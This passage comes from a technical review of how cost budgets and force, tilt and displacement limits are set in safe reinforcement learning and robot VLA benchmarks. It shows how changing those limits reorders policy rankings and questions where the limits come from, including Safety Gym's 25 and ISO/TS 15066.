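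Any policy that stays within 43.2 also stays within 144, so the best achievable reward can't fall as the limit rises, and the constraint itself can't explain CUP's result. F1 does differ slightly from the reward CUP was maximizing, which includes terms such as keeping the fingertips near their target keys. Either CUP's training went worse at 144 or three seeds were too few to show the trend. In either case, the sweep measures how well two algorithms learn in five million steps. The failures at 4.32 show only that these runs didn't bring the cost down to the limit, and a longer run might.

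Xu and colleagues also varied the number of hands while holding the budget at 14.4. Policies with four hands had lower rewards and more trouble reducing their cost than policies with two or three. They caution that extra hands change the available interactions as well as the size of the control problem, so meeting the budget isn't the only thing that became harder. Still, the same numerical budget is not an equivalent constraint in two-hand and four-hand tasks.

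### Policies that take the budget as an input

Training a new policy for every budget takes a lot of compute, and an operator may not know the budget until the robot is in use. Some researchers therefore make the budget one of the policy's inputs, so a single network can run at budgets of 10, 20 or 40 without retraining. The network's weights stay fixed but its actions depend on the budget, so a sweep still requires running new episodes at every budget instead of re-scoring old ones.

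The constrained decision transformer (CDT) is a well-known design of this type. Using recorded episodes, its network learns to predict the action taken at each step from the situation and the return and cost still to come in that episode. In use, the operator enters a desired return and a cost budget. After each step, the program subtracts the reward earned and the cost incurred, so the network always receives what remains of both.

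This procedure treats the budget as a value to match. If the operator enters 10, the network imitates recorded episodes that cost 10, whereas a constraint would allow any cost up to 10. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this blurs the difference between return, which the robot should maximize, and cost, which it only has to limit.

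They also prove a bound on the mismatch between the requested and the actual averages. Assuming unlimited data and a network that can represent any policy, the gap is at most a constant times

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $\varepsilon$ is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual outcome, and $\alpha$ is the smallest share of recorded behaviour, from any starting point, that has exactly the requested return and cost. If half the recorded episodes match the request, the bracket is 4. If one in a thousand does, it is 1,002. An operator who asks for a high return at a very low cost is often asking for something that the recordings hardly contain.

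The bound supports the general point better than it predicts any particular cost. For an episode of 1,000 steps, $H^2$ is a million, so the bound is useful only when the environment is almost perfectly predictable. The printed inequality for cost also limits only how far the actual cost can fall below the requested cost, but safety depends on how far it can rise above it. The steps of the proof seem to work in both directions, though.

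Bai and colleagues built a modified version, RCDT, which gives more weight to recorded episodes with high return and low cost, steers the network towards actions with high estimated value, and adds a cost penalty. The penalty's size follows the same update rule as the Lagrangian method, with a reference cost of 10 in every experiment. This reference cost is at or below every budget tested, so the training still includes its own limit, whatever budget the operator sets later.

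Across 34 tasks, CDT's average cost was above the requested budget on 11 and RCDT's on five. On both difficulty levels of a task in which a car has to circle inside a boundary, RCDT's cost was more than twice the budget. On the Walker2d speed task, it used about 1 per cent of the budget. This is acceptable because a budget is a ceiling, and the return was as high as CDT's, but the requested budget had little to do with the result. The published figures are averages over three budgets per task, so they don't show whether the cost rose and fell with the requested budget.

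Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, measured whether policies stayed within budget in each episode. Their policies face an unfamiliar task with frozen weights and improve over successive attempts because the network's input includes the record of earlier attempts. The input also includes the remaining budget. The basic version, Safe AD, learns from the recorded attempts of a hand-built teacher that explores more when it has more budget left.

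The second version, A-Lag, updates the Lagrange multiplier during use instead of during training. The multiplier starts at zero, rises after each episode that goes over budget and falls after each one that stays under. In the next episode, the program uses it to make actions with a high predicted cost less likely. The budget therefore affects behaviour both as an input and through the multiplier.

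For each test, the team drew a budget at random from a fixed range and recorded the average overrun and how often episodes exceeded the budget (the violation rate).

| Environment | Budget range | Mean cost, Safe AD / A-Lag | Violation rate, Safe AD / A-Lag | Average overrun, Safe AD / A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom (grid maze) | 1–15 | 3.85 / 3.45 | 23% / 18% | 0.60 / 0.39 |
| PointGoal | 10–50 | 10.0 / 9.7 | 14% / 14% | 4.20 / 3.88 |
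| CarGoal | 10–50 | 14.8 / 11.8 | 21% / 16% | 5.84 / 3.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 0–15 | 3.70 / 3.59 | 12% / 16% | 2.46 / 1.99 |
| Ant | 0–15 | 5.55 / 4.08 | 36% / 18% | 2.17 / 2.23 |

Neither version keeps its cost close to the budget. A-Lag's mean cost is between a third and a little over half of the average budget in every environment, yet about one episode in six exceeds its budget. Judging the pooled results by mean cost would miss all of those violations. Compared with the same network with the penalty set to zero, the adaptive penalty lowered the violation rate in all five environments, although the change in PointGoal was tiny.

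Which version keeps to the budget better depends on whether the measure is how often it exceeds the budget or by how much. On Ant, A-Lag exceeds the budget half as often as Safe AD, but by about 12 units each time compared with 6, so their overall average overruns are nearly equal. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag exceeds the budget more often but by less.

Training with random starting budgets improved both return and cost for both methods, Safe AD and A-Lag, in only two of the five environments, DarkRoom and HalfCheetah. When every recorded attempt started with the largest budget, the data had no examples of starting with a small one. Random budgets covered the possible inputs more evenly in all five environments, which is roughly what the theorem about CDT requires. In DarkRoom, they cut the violation rate by 8.5 percentage points for Safe AD and 9.7 for A-Lag. In PointGoal, they nearly doubled the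 success rate but raised the mean cost for both methods.

Kwon and colleagues also ran a version of CDT on the same tests. On Ant, its mean cost was 43, nearly three times the largest budget it could have received. This may be weak evidence of how CDT performs as originally designed, because their version receives the budget only once, at the start of the network's input, instead of updating it at every step, and they did not tune its settings separately.

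## Fixed vision-language-action policies scored under different limits

Most VLA policies are trained without a budget, so an evaluator can change the limit by re-scoring alone. SafeVLA-Bench (Fan et al., June 2026) did this with 24 policies. Average safety rates shifted a great deal and the rankings shifted less, though changing the force limit affected the rankings more than the paper's summary suggests.

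### Eight limits, one violation

Fan's team ran existing policies on LIBERO and on RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, without changing the tasks or the success criteria. They logged forces, positions and joint torques 20 times a second and scored the logs afterwards. Eighteen policies ran on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365, which makes 27 policy–benchmark entries, with three policies appearing in both. Each LIBERO entry covers four suites of ten tasks, with 20 episodes per task, and each RoboCasa-365 entry covers 18 kinds of task, with 50 episodes each, for a total of 22,500 episodes.

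The team scores each episode against up to eight limits:

| What the limit applies to | Limit |
|---|---|
| Force between the arm and furniture | 200 N |
| Force between a held object and furniture | 200 N |
| Largest force at any contact | 200 N |
| Movement of an object that is not part of the task | 5 mm |
| Tilt of a held object while the robot carries it | 15° |
| Downward slip of a gripped object | 2 cm |
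| Torque at any joint | 87 N·m |
| Contact between two parts of the arm | none |

Between three and seven of these limits apply to any one task. The tilt limit, for example, doesn't apply to putting a wine bottle into a rack, because the task requires tilting the bottle by about 60 degrees. One violation makes the whole episode unsafe.

Besides the safety rate, the team reports the share of all episodes that succeed but are unsafe, and a severity index. The index measures how far an episode's worst violation goes past the limit. For force, it is 0 up to 200 N, 0.5 at 300 N and 1 from 400 N upwards. The published score is the average over all episodes, which is close to the average overrun described earlier, except that each episode's index is capped.

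On LIBERO, fifteen policies complete more than 90 per cent of their tasks, yet each breaks a limit in 18 to 28 per cent of episodes. VLA-Adapter has the highest safety rate, 82.0 per cent, and π0-FAST the lowest, 71.8. On RoboCasa-365, safety rates run from 40.7 to 53.1 per cent. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completes the most tasks there, 81.9 per cent against 68.3 for the next policy, but ranks sixth of nine by safety rate. The ranking also depends on which measure of safety is used. On RoboCasa-365, π0 has the fewest unsafe successes, 12.3 per cent of episodes, but the worst severity score. Its unsafe successes are few partly because it succeeds only a third of the time.

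Some unsafe episodes are due more to the task than to the policy. In one kitchen task, moving an item from a drawer to the counter, every successful episode of every policy broke a limit. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the task requires contact that breaks a limit or whether the limit should be looser for this task.

The evaluation also included a cheap real arm, with two of the eight limits judged from video. Four of the arm's 26 successful attempts were unsafe because the object slipped or dropped too early, though it still ended up in the box.

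The safety verdicts can also be used in training. For π0.5 on one LIBERO suite, Fan's team built 607 pairs of successful episodes, each with one safe and one unsafe episode that began from the same state. Training the policy to prefer the safe episodes raised its safety rate from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent, averaged over three runs. Almost all the unsafe episodes had pushed a bystander object more than 5 mm, and the final test used the same 5 mm limit. A looser limit would eliminate some of those pairs, so training would produce a different policy, just as changing the limit does for the constrained algorithms in the previous section.

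### A force ceiling as a budget for the worst moment

Under a rule that allows no violations, an event threshold such as 200 newtons also works as a budget. An episode stays within the force limit exactly when its largest force is below 200 N, so the largest force plays the part of the episode's cost and 200 the part of the budget. If $f_t$ is the largest contact force at step $t$ and $F$ is the ceiling, the safety rate is

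$$S(F) = \Pr\big[\max_t f_t < F \ \text{ and the episode breaks no other limit}\big]$$

$S(F)$ never falls as $F$ rises, and the other limits set its maximum. Two policies change order wherever their curves cross, as with any other cost-distribution curve. Raising $F$ greatly helps a policy that mostly fails by hitting things too hard, but does little for one that mostly fails by nudging bystander objects.

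The violation rates that Fan's team published for each limit are enough to show some of these changes in rank. On LIBERO-Object, where the robot puts groceries in a basket, the policy π-RL-130 has a safety rate of 87.0 per cent and ranks 17th of 18. It exceeded 200 N in 12 per cent of episodes and moved a bystander object in another 1 per cent. The leader, π0.5, has a safety rate of 98.0 per cent and committed each violation in 1 per cent of episodes. If the force limit were so high that no policy exceeded it, both would score 99.0 per cent and tie for first with a third policy, MolmoAct2.

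On another suite, LIBERO-Goal, the order reverses. X-VLA is the safest policy at 75.0 per cent, ahead of SimVLA at 71.0. Without any force violations, SimVLA would reach 94.0 per cent and X-VLA at most 89.0, so their curves must cross above 200 N.

### Kendall's tau and swapped pairs

To measure how much a whole ranking moves, Fan and colleagues use Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If $C$ pairs of policies keep their order and $D$ pairs swap, then for $n$ policies without ties

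$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

By pass rate, the three invented policies from earlier ranked A, C, B at a budget of 10 and B, A, C at 22. One pair (A and C) kept its order and two pairs swapped, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 on average for unrelated ones.

The share of swapped pairs is $(1-\tau)/2$. Eighteen policies make 153 pairs, so a tau of 0.84 means about 12 pairs have swapped, and a tau of 0.55 means about 34 have. The nine kitchen policies make 36 pairs, so the same values mean about three and eight swapped pairs. These conversions are rough because the team uses tau-b, a variant that adjusts for ties. Ties are common when each safety rate comes from 200 episodes and moves in steps of half a percentage point.

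Tau can be fairly high even when one policy moves far in the ranking. If the last of 18 policies jumps to first place and the others keep their order, 17 pairs swap and tau is still 0.78.

### What happened when the limits moved

Fan's team changed one limit at a time and re-scored the same episodes. In a separate test, re-scoring 600 episodes took 1.3 seconds on one processor core. The table gives the average safety rate on each benchmark and compares each new ranking with the original. There are five rankings, one for each LIBERO suite and one for RoboCasa-365.

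| Limit changed | Safety rate, LIBERO | Safety rate, RoboCasa-365 | Mean tau | Suites where the safest policy stayed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original limits) | 78.1% | 49.1% | – | – |
| Force, 100 N | 60.9% | 26.3% | 0.55 | 3 of 5 |
| Force, 500 N | 87.0% | 76.8% | 0.68 | 0 of 5 |
| Displacement, 10 mm | 80.3% | 49.2% | 0.83 | 5 of 5 |
| Tilt, 20° | 78.7% | 50.1% | 0.96 | 5 of 5 |
| Tilt, 30° | 79.1% | 53.0% | 0.87 | 4 of 5 |
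| Torque, 176 N·m | 78.1% | 49.1% | 1.00 | 5 of 5 |
| Displacement, 50 mm | 84.5% | 49.3% | 0.66 | 4 of 5 |
| All relaxed together | 94.9% | 81.8% | 0.44 | 0 of 5 |

The force ceiling affects the average safety rate far more than the choice of policy does. Raising the ceiling from 100 to 500 N increases the average by 26 points on LIBERO and by 50 on RoboCasa-365. At 200 N, the best and worst policies differ by about 10 points on LIBERO and 12 on RoboCasa-365. If two papers use different ceilings, the difference between their safety rates may be mostly due to the ceilings.

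The limits also affect the finding that successful robots are often unsafe, much more for LIBERO than for the RoboCasa-365 kitchen tasks. At the original limits, 19.6 per cent of LIBERO successes and 45.9 per cent of RoboCasa-365 successes are unsafe. With every limit relaxed, the figures fall to 2.4 and 19.0 per cent. Fan and colleagues reasonably object that a displacement limit of 50 mm no longer separates touching an object from pushing it, so the last two rows of the table measure something different. They count only the six changes above those rows as moderate.

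For those six changes, the paper concludes that "rankings survive moderate threshold perturbation". Its evidence is 90 comparisons (six changes, five suites and three measures of safety), in which tau averaged 0.84 and the top policy stayed the same in 72.

In 33 of the 90 comparisons, however, no score changed. Fifteen of these are the torque comparisons, where no policy came near the limit, so doubling it could make no difference. The other 18 concern tilt on three LIBERO suites where the tilt limit doesn't apply. All 33 count as perfect agreement. In the remaining 57, mean tau is 0.75, which corresponds to about one swapped pair in eight, and the top policy stays first in 39. Fan's team also reports these figures, but 0.75 is the better summary of what happens when a limit matters.

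That average combines rankings that change little when the tilt or displacement limit changes with rankings that change more when the force limit does. When the force limit changes, mean tau over the three measures is about 0.65, and the top policy stays first in 16 of 30 comparisons. When policies are ranked by safety rate alone, the top one stays first in three of ten. Policies also break the force limit in more episodes than any other limit, so benchmark users should worry most about changes to it.

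Some changes of leader involve tiny margins, and the team counts a sole leader falling into a tie as a change. On LIBERO-Spatial, the published violation rates show that only MolmoAct2 could have caught VLA-Adapter at 500 N, and it could only have tied or led by one episode in 200. On LIBERO-Goal, by contrast, SimVLA eventually leads X-VLA by at least five points.

Five of the six moderate changes relax a limit. The only one that tightens a limit, force at 100 N, gives the lowest tau for all three measures. A displacement limit of 2.5 mm or a tilt limit of 10 degrees might change the rankings more than the relaxed limits did, since episodes that now pass could exceed a stricter limit.

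The severity index is the steadiest of the three measures under the moderate changes, with a mean tau of 0.87 against 0.81 for the safety rate. This is probably because an episode just past the limit adds almost nothing to the index but counts in full against the safety rate.

### Forgiving a single bad step

With all of these changes, the number of violations allowed per episode stays at zero. The closest thing to a changed cost budget is another test, which counts a force violation only if the force stays above 200 N for at least two consecutive steps (a tenth of a second) and leaves everything else the same.

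This removes 64 per cent of the force violations on LIBERO and 30 per cent on RoboCasa-365. The share is larger on LIBERO because its force violations are usually shorter. For the fifteen high-success LIBERO policies, the share of episodes that are unsafe falls from 18–28 per cent to 10–22 per cent. On the kitchen tasks, the share of successes that are unsafe falls from 38–56 per cent to 26–46 per cent. The gap between success and safety narrows but clearly remains.

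Allowing one step of excess force reorders the policies about as much as raising the force ceiling by a factor of 2.5, to 500 N. Mean tau is 0.72 for the safety rate, 0.68 for unsafe successes and 0.83 for severity. The top policy stays first in 7 of 15 comparisons, compared with 6 of 15 at 500 N.

The duration test allows no more than one violating step in a row, while a cost budget of one allows only one in the whole episode. An episode with ten separate one-step spikes therefore passes the duration test despite a total cost of 10, while an episode with two consecutive spikes fails with a total of 2. A designer worried about damage from sustained pressing might prefer the duration test, and one worried about repeated knocks might prefer a cost budget.

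Another reason to doubt one-step spikes is that the physics engine calculates contact forces once per step, which smooths brief impacts. Fan and colleagues warn that the size of a peak depends partly on the engine. A ranking that depends on whether such peaks count may therefore reflect the simulator as much as the robot. But real impacts are also brief, so discarding every one-step spike could discard the most dangerous events.

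### Limits in other VLA benchmarks

Other benchmarks for VLA policies add up harm over an episode, so they are closer to Safety Gym's cost budgets. Most set one fixed limit or none.

*OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) gives every object in a simulated household a health score that starts at 100. At each step, the simulator subtracts damage in proportion to how far a force, a temperature or an amount of liquid exceeds what the object can withstand. In tests of policies that learned from human demonstrations, a task counts as safely completed only if every object's health stays above 95, which is in effect a budget of five points of damage per object.

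In a separate test of GR00T, a VLA policy from Nvidia, the team defines safe completion as completing the task without any damage. The benchmark therefore has two limits, but the main experiments do not score any policy under both.

GR00T picked up a scrubber without damage in 8 per cent of episodes and opened a microwave door without damage in 4 per cent. These rates are similar, but average health was 85 with the scrubber and 34 with the microwave. The damage was evidently much milder in the scrubber task, so a second, looser limit would probably separate the two.

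*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets two thresholds for each hazard, based on the margin between the robot and the hazard, such as the distance to a hot surface beyond the required minimum. A negative margin counts as a violation and a small positive margin as a warning. Cost accumulates throughout the warning zone and grows as the robot gets closer to the hazard. In one episode, a robot lifting a pot spent 62 per cent of the time in a warning or violation zone, although only one of the three hazards shown reached a violation. The cost of such an episode depends heavily on how wide the designer makes the warning zone.

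Lyu's team publishes results for one setting of these thresholds, but reports safe success in two ways. One is the share of episodes that succeed without a violation, and the other discounts each of those episodes by its accumulated cost. Four policies rank in the same order on both measures, at 42, 30, 24 and 20 per cent before the discount and 35, 22, 16 and 12 per cent after it. They also rank in that order on average cost. Because their scores differ this much, a moderate change of threshold seems less likely to reverse their ranking than that of the LIBERO policies, whose scores are closer together, though the published averages can't rule it out.

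*VLA-Arena* and SafeVLA's test environment both use cumulative cost. *VLA-Arena* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has 170 tasks in four groups, one of them devoted to safety. The project's leaderboard (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows cumulative cost beside the success rate for the safety tasks, with no pass limit. Its three difficulty levels change the task but not how much cost is acceptable.

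SafeVLA, the training method with a budget for each safety cost, comes with a household environment called Safety-CHORES. *ShieldVLA* lists the environment's hazards as corners, blind spots, fragile collections, critical points and dangerous equipment. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) ran SafeVLA's trained policies in Safety-CHORES and reported mean cumulative cost and success, again without a pass limit. In another experiment, they counted successes with zero violations. Neither set of results shows how the ranking of policies changes with the cost budget.

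Their averages do make it possible to apply budgets afterwards. The experiments kept the policy's weights fixed and varied only how the robot chose among the actions the policy proposed. RCD favours actions with a good immediate safety margin. VICS-G intervenes when, for example, the robot is about to repeat a failed move, and VICS-S adds rules written for the particular task. The table shows results from 172 episodes of an object-fetching task, using the safety-trained policy. The last column applies the mean-cost rule, then uses success to choose among the methods that pass.

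| How the robot chose its actions | Mean cost | Success | Budgets at which it ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCD | 1.74 | 36.6% | 1.74 to just under 3.01 |
| VICS-G | 3.01 | 55.8% | 3.01 to just under 3.47 |
| The policy's own choice | 3.47 | 57.0% | 3.47 to just under 4.79 |
| VICS-S | 4.79 | 58.7% | 4.79 and above |

Each of the four policies ranks first at some budget. The last three had 96, 98 and 101 successes, so the order among them means little. The difference between RCD and VICS-G is a real trade-off, since VICS-G had 33 more successes but incurred about 1.3 more units of cost per episode.

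RCD's low cost also comes partly from unfinished episodes. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a robot can keep its cost down by ending an episode before it reaches the goal. When they disturbed the robot's movements on the same task, RCD had the lowest mean cost of five methods, 1.98 against 4.33 for the policy's own choice, but it also had the smallest share of episodes that succeeded without a violation, 23.1 per cent against 28.6.

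## How benchmark designers have justified their limits

When a limit decides which policy passes or ranks first, readers need to know why the designer chose it. Many designers give no reason. The others base their limits on the difficulty of the task, the costs in recorded data, a published safety standard, or the view that no violation is acceptable.

### How 25 became the usual budget

Ray and colleagues used a budget of 25 in Safety Gym, which lets a robot spend 2.5 per cent of each episode doing something unsafe. They don't explain why they chose 25. They cite engineering practice, including NASA's safety requirements, to justify using constraints, but they don't take their limit from those sources.

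The environments offer no obvious basis for choosing a cost limit. The team describes them as inspired by practical safety problems, not as exact simulations, and a hazard that could stand for a puddle or a stairwell doesn't imply any particular limit.

Later projects kept the limit of 25. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the SafePO collection of safe reinforcement-learning code, uses it in an example and also gives no reason. A note on the page says that the training runs are as long as Safety Gym's, so the limit probably came from there too. *On-Policy Algorithms*, a page from the larger OmniSafe code library, reports results for 20 algorithms on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all with a limit of 25. In 2026, Tomilin and colleagues made 25 the default for all eight tasks in CRAX.

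One of Safety Gym's creators soon used other limits. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) kept 25 for the simplest robot and task, but used 50 for a car that presses buttons and up to 200 for a four-legged robot that does the same. At 200, the robot is allowed to spend a fifth of the episode in violation. They give no reason for these numbers either, but the choice matters less here because they were testing whether the PID method described earlier could hold the cost at a target. In two tests they moved the target during training, from 10 to 35 in one and from 50 to 100 in the other. Any target that the agent can reach and would otherwise exceed is enough for such a test, but a target chosen arbitrarily is a poor definition of safe.

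The best argument for keeping the cost limit at 25 is that results with the same limit are easier to compare. Tomilin's team used that limit to check their simulator against Safety-Gymnasium. They trained the same kind of algorithm in both, on a four-legged robot with the same speed limit, and both times the return settled near 3,000 and the cost near 25. For this test, though, they also shortened their episodes to 1,000 steps, half the length they normally use for that task.

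### The same 25 on different tasks

In the rest of CRAX, the budget stays at 25 while the episode length changes. If each unsafe step incurs a cost of 1, that budget allows unsafe steps for 12.5 per cent of a 200-step episode in which an arm reaches for a target, but only 1.25 per cent of a 2,000-step episode in which a robot pushes a block. The cost of an unsafe step often differs from 1. In one walking task it grows with how far a foot lands inside a hazard, and in the navigation tasks a robot can incur cost from several hazards at once. Tomilin and colleagues also warn that their versions of the navigation tasks are harder than the originals, so the scores aren't comparable with published ones even at the same limit.

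On some tasks a budget of 25 has no effect. PPO, which ignores cost, stayed within that budget on two of the eight tasks at the easiest difficulty level. In one of them, a humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling. PPO had a mean cost of 20.2 and the highest return, so it ranked as the best safe algorithm. At a limit of 20, PPOSauté would have ranked first instead, with a mean cost of 17.3.

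OmniSafe's results show how much the strictness of a cost limit of 25 varies between tasks, even when every episode has 1,000 steps. The table compares PPO with its constrained version, PPO-Lagrangian, on three tasks.

| Task | PPO's mean cost | 25 as a share of that | PPO's return | PPO-Lagrangian's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot reaches goals | 56 | 45% | 25.4 | 13.0 |
| Car presses buttons | 374 | 7% | 17.5 | 0.3 |
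| Humanoid runs under a speed limit | 960 | 3% | 9,116 | 6,624 |

The humanoid must cut its violations by 97 per cent, yet it keeps 73 per cent of its return because it can run a little slower. The car needs a slightly smaller cut but loses almost all of its return, and its mean cost is still 55.5, more than twice the budget. A budget of 25 therefore limits the car's performance far more than the humanoid's, a difference that can't be predicted from the budget or the required cut in violations.

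The ranking in the car task also depends on whether a cost equal to the limit counts as safe. Two algorithms have a mean cost of exactly 25.00 with no variation, apparently because their episodes end when the cost reaches the limit. Ray and colleagues define a policy as safe if its cost is at most 25, which puts one of these two algorithms first, with a return of 4.47. Tomilin and colleagues require a cost below 25, which rules out both and puts a different algorithm first, with a return of −0.31.

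### Limits that rise with difficulty

Some designers respond by giving each task its own limit. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, use a limit of 5 for three running tasks, 20 for reaching goals, 35 for pushing a box and 40 for pressing buttons. They argue that researchers learn little from a single limit, because a loose one is meaningless on simple tasks and a tight one makes complex tasks infeasible. They call limits that scale with difficulty a standard protocol, though Safety Gym, OmniSafe and CRAX each apply one limit to all their tasks. The limits Spoor and colleagues recommend, described earlier, also vary by task.

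Li's team tested the argument by training four algorithms again with a limit of 20 on every task. On pushing and button-pressing, they report, returns fell to near zero for every method, which made the methods impossible to tell apart. These are the figures for pushing:

| Algorithm | Return, limit 35 | Mean cost, limit 35 | Return, limit 20 | Mean cost, limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4.77 | 36.2 | 1.81 | 19.8 |
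| PbCRL | 3.20 | 34.9 | 1.77 | 20.7 |
| PPO-BT | 4.09 | 41.9 | 1.90 | 28 |
| RLSF | 1.07 | 20.1 | 0.73 | 14.4 |

PPO-Lagrangian receives the true costs during training. The other three methods, including the team's own PbCRL, have to infer what counts as unsafe from judgments about recorded attempts.

The returns do bunch together at 20, with three of the four between 1.77 and 1.90, but the costs still range from 14 to 28. A strict mean-cost rule also gives a different winner at each limit. PbCRL comes first at 35, where PPO-Lagrangian fails by about one unit, and PPO-Lagrangian comes first at 20, where PbCRL fails by less than one. These margins are well within the variation between training runs, so neither result is much evidence that one method is better. But choosing 35 over 20 did determine whether the team's own method passed.

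The same experiment gives little support to the other half of the argument, that loose limits mean nothing on simple tasks. When the limit on the three running tasks rose from 5 to 20, PPO-Lagrangian's return increased by at most 7 per cent, but its mean cost rose to about 20 on all three, so the limit was still holding the cost down. PPO-BT exceeded the limit on two of the tasks when it was 5 and on all three when it was 20, so the looser limit separated the methods at least as well.

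Low returns also don't prove that a limit is infeasible, because the algorithms may be bad at the task. In Safety Gym, PPO-Lagrangian trained for a budget of 25 kept about a third of the unconstrained return with the simple Point robot and none of it with the four-legged one. Ray and colleagues took this as a sign that the field needed better algorithms, not a higher budget. Tomilin's team raised the returns of three algorithms on their own version of the pushing task from between 25 and 34 to more than 80 by changing one training setting unrelated to safety. The budget was 25 throughout, and the mean costs stayed within one unit of it. If the team had raised the budget because the first returns were low, they might never have looked for the better setting.

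A more basic objection is that the limits make "safe" mean different things on different tasks. In the navigation tasks of Li and colleagues, each step in contact with an obstacle costs 1 and every episode lasts 1,000 steps. The limit is 20 for reaching goals and 40 for pressing buttons, so a robot with a mean cost of 30 counts as unsafe on the first task and safe on the second, although it touches obstacles for the same number of steps on average. The limits describe how hard it is to avoid collisions on each task, not how much harm the collisions do.

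The team's own method makes this awkward. It is meant for cases where nobody can write the limit down, so that a program has to infer it from people's judgments of which attempts were safe. In the robot experiments no people took part. A program compared the true cost of each recorded attempt with the limit for that task and labelled the attempt accordingly. A person watching the recordings would presumably not accept twice as many collisions because the robot had buttons to press. (Someone might accept more risk for a more valuable task, such as a rescue, but value and difficulty are different things.)

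Setting limits according to task difficulty is a reasonable way to compare learning algorithms, for the same reason that examiners avoid questions that everyone or nobody can answer. But the result should then be described modestly, for example as "met the target for this task", because "safe" suggests that someone has considered what the violations would do.

### Limits taken from data or from a baseline

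Researchers who train policies on recorded episodes can base the limit on those recordings. *SaFormer* (2023) does this using percentiles of the costs in its dataset. A fifth of the recorded episodes, for instance, stay within a limit set at the 20th percentile.

There is a sound technical reason for setting the limit at a percentile. A policy that learns only from recordings is unlikely to achieve a cost far below any it has seen, and a percentile guarantees that some of the recordings fall within the limit. The theorem by Bai and colleagues, described earlier, supports this reasoning, since its guarantee weakens as matching examples become rarer.

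The drawback is that the limit depends on the behaviour of whoever made the recordings. If a more careless robot had produced the data and every episode had twice the cost, the limit would double and the same share of episodes would pass. A percentile therefore shows how a policy compares with the recorded behaviour. It can serve as a safety limit only if there is separate evidence that the episodes within the limit were safe enough.

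Designers can also set limits relative to an agent that ignores safety. Tomilin and colleagues do this for the event threshold in their running tasks. At the easiest level, the speed limit is the speed an unconstrained agent with the same body reaches, and the two harder levels use 75 and 50 per cent of it. This gives every robot a limit it can approach. A single absolute speed would not ensure this, because one body runs at 3.2 metres per second and another hops at 0.7.

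But a baseline speed depends on how the agent that set it was trained. On the humanoid version of the easiest level, PPO had a mean cost of 1,153 in episodes of up to 2,000 steps, so it apparently spent much of its time above what was supposed to be an unconstrained agent's speed. Either its speed varied a great deal or it had learned to run faster than the agent that set the limit. Half of a robot's usual speed also doesn't correspond to any level of harm, since a heavy robot could still break someone's leg at that speed and a light one might be harmless at full speed.

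### A force limit borrowed from a safety standard

Fan and colleagues take the 200-newton limit in SafeVLA-Bench as a proxy from ISO/TS 15066, the International Organization for Standardization's 2016 technical specification for robots that work beside people without a fence.

The specification limits both force and pressure, and the two sets of limits have different origins. For pressure, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against various points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The force limits come from a review of 188 earlier sources, and aim to keep contact below the level that could cause a minor injury such as a bruise. They vary with the part of the body:

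| Part of the body | Limit for sustained contact | Limit for brief contact |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | none, because the robot must not strike it |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 420 N |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N |

In sustained contact, the robot traps or presses on the person. In brief contact, the person can recoil, and the limit is twice as high. A single ceiling of 200 newtons is therefore too high when a robot pins someone's hand to a table, but stricter than the specification requires when it briefly knocks the hand. The force violations that Fan's team recorded were typically brief.

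The larger mismatch is that no people appear in these tasks, in which the robot touches furniture, groceries and crockery. A wine glass would break well below 200 newtons, a force that may leave a kitchen counter unmarked. OopsieVerse, the household benchmark with health scores, suits these tasks better because it gives each object its own tolerance.

Fan's team could reply that contact with furniture is a stand-in for contact with people, since a robot that slams into a cupboard might have slammed into a hand resting on it. This is a fair reason to record the force, but a force measured against furniture doesn't translate directly to a person. Flesh is softer than a cupboard, so the same movement produces a lower peak force against it. A robot that exceeds 200 newtons against wood might stay well below that against an arm.

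The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, makes a single force limit look even less suitable. ISO moved the material from ISO/TS 15066, including the limits on contact with people, from a separate technical specification into the second part of the full international standard, which covers complete robot installations. ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only an application can be collaborative. The same arm might be acceptable with a soft gripper and a sponge and unacceptable with a knife. A benchmark that applies one force limit to every object and task ignores this difference.

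Still, a limit taken from an outside source has an advantage over an unexplained 25. Nobody adjusted the number to suit the policies in the test, and critics can look up what it was for and explain why it doesn't fit, as this section has just done. The benchmark's torque limit of 87 newton-metres fits its purpose much better. It matches the maximum rating of the larger joints on the Franka arm that LIBERO simulates, so it protects the joints whose torque is measured.

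### Budgets of zero

A designer who allows no violations doesn't have to defend a limit of 25 or 40. *SB-TRPO* and SafeVLA-Bench both do this. Li and colleagues come close in two simulated driving tasks, where the limit on mean cost is 0.1 and the car incurs cost for leaving the road, speeding or getting too close to other vehicles. If each violation adds at least 1 to the cost, a policy within that limit can commit violations in at most one episode in ten.

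The case for a budget of zero is strongest when a single violation would be a disaster. Tomilin and colleagues give the example of controlling a nuclear reactor, which leaves no margin for error. A zero budget is also easy to understand and needs no adjustment for episode length. With a budget of 25, a designer who doubles the episode length has to decide whether to double the budget too.

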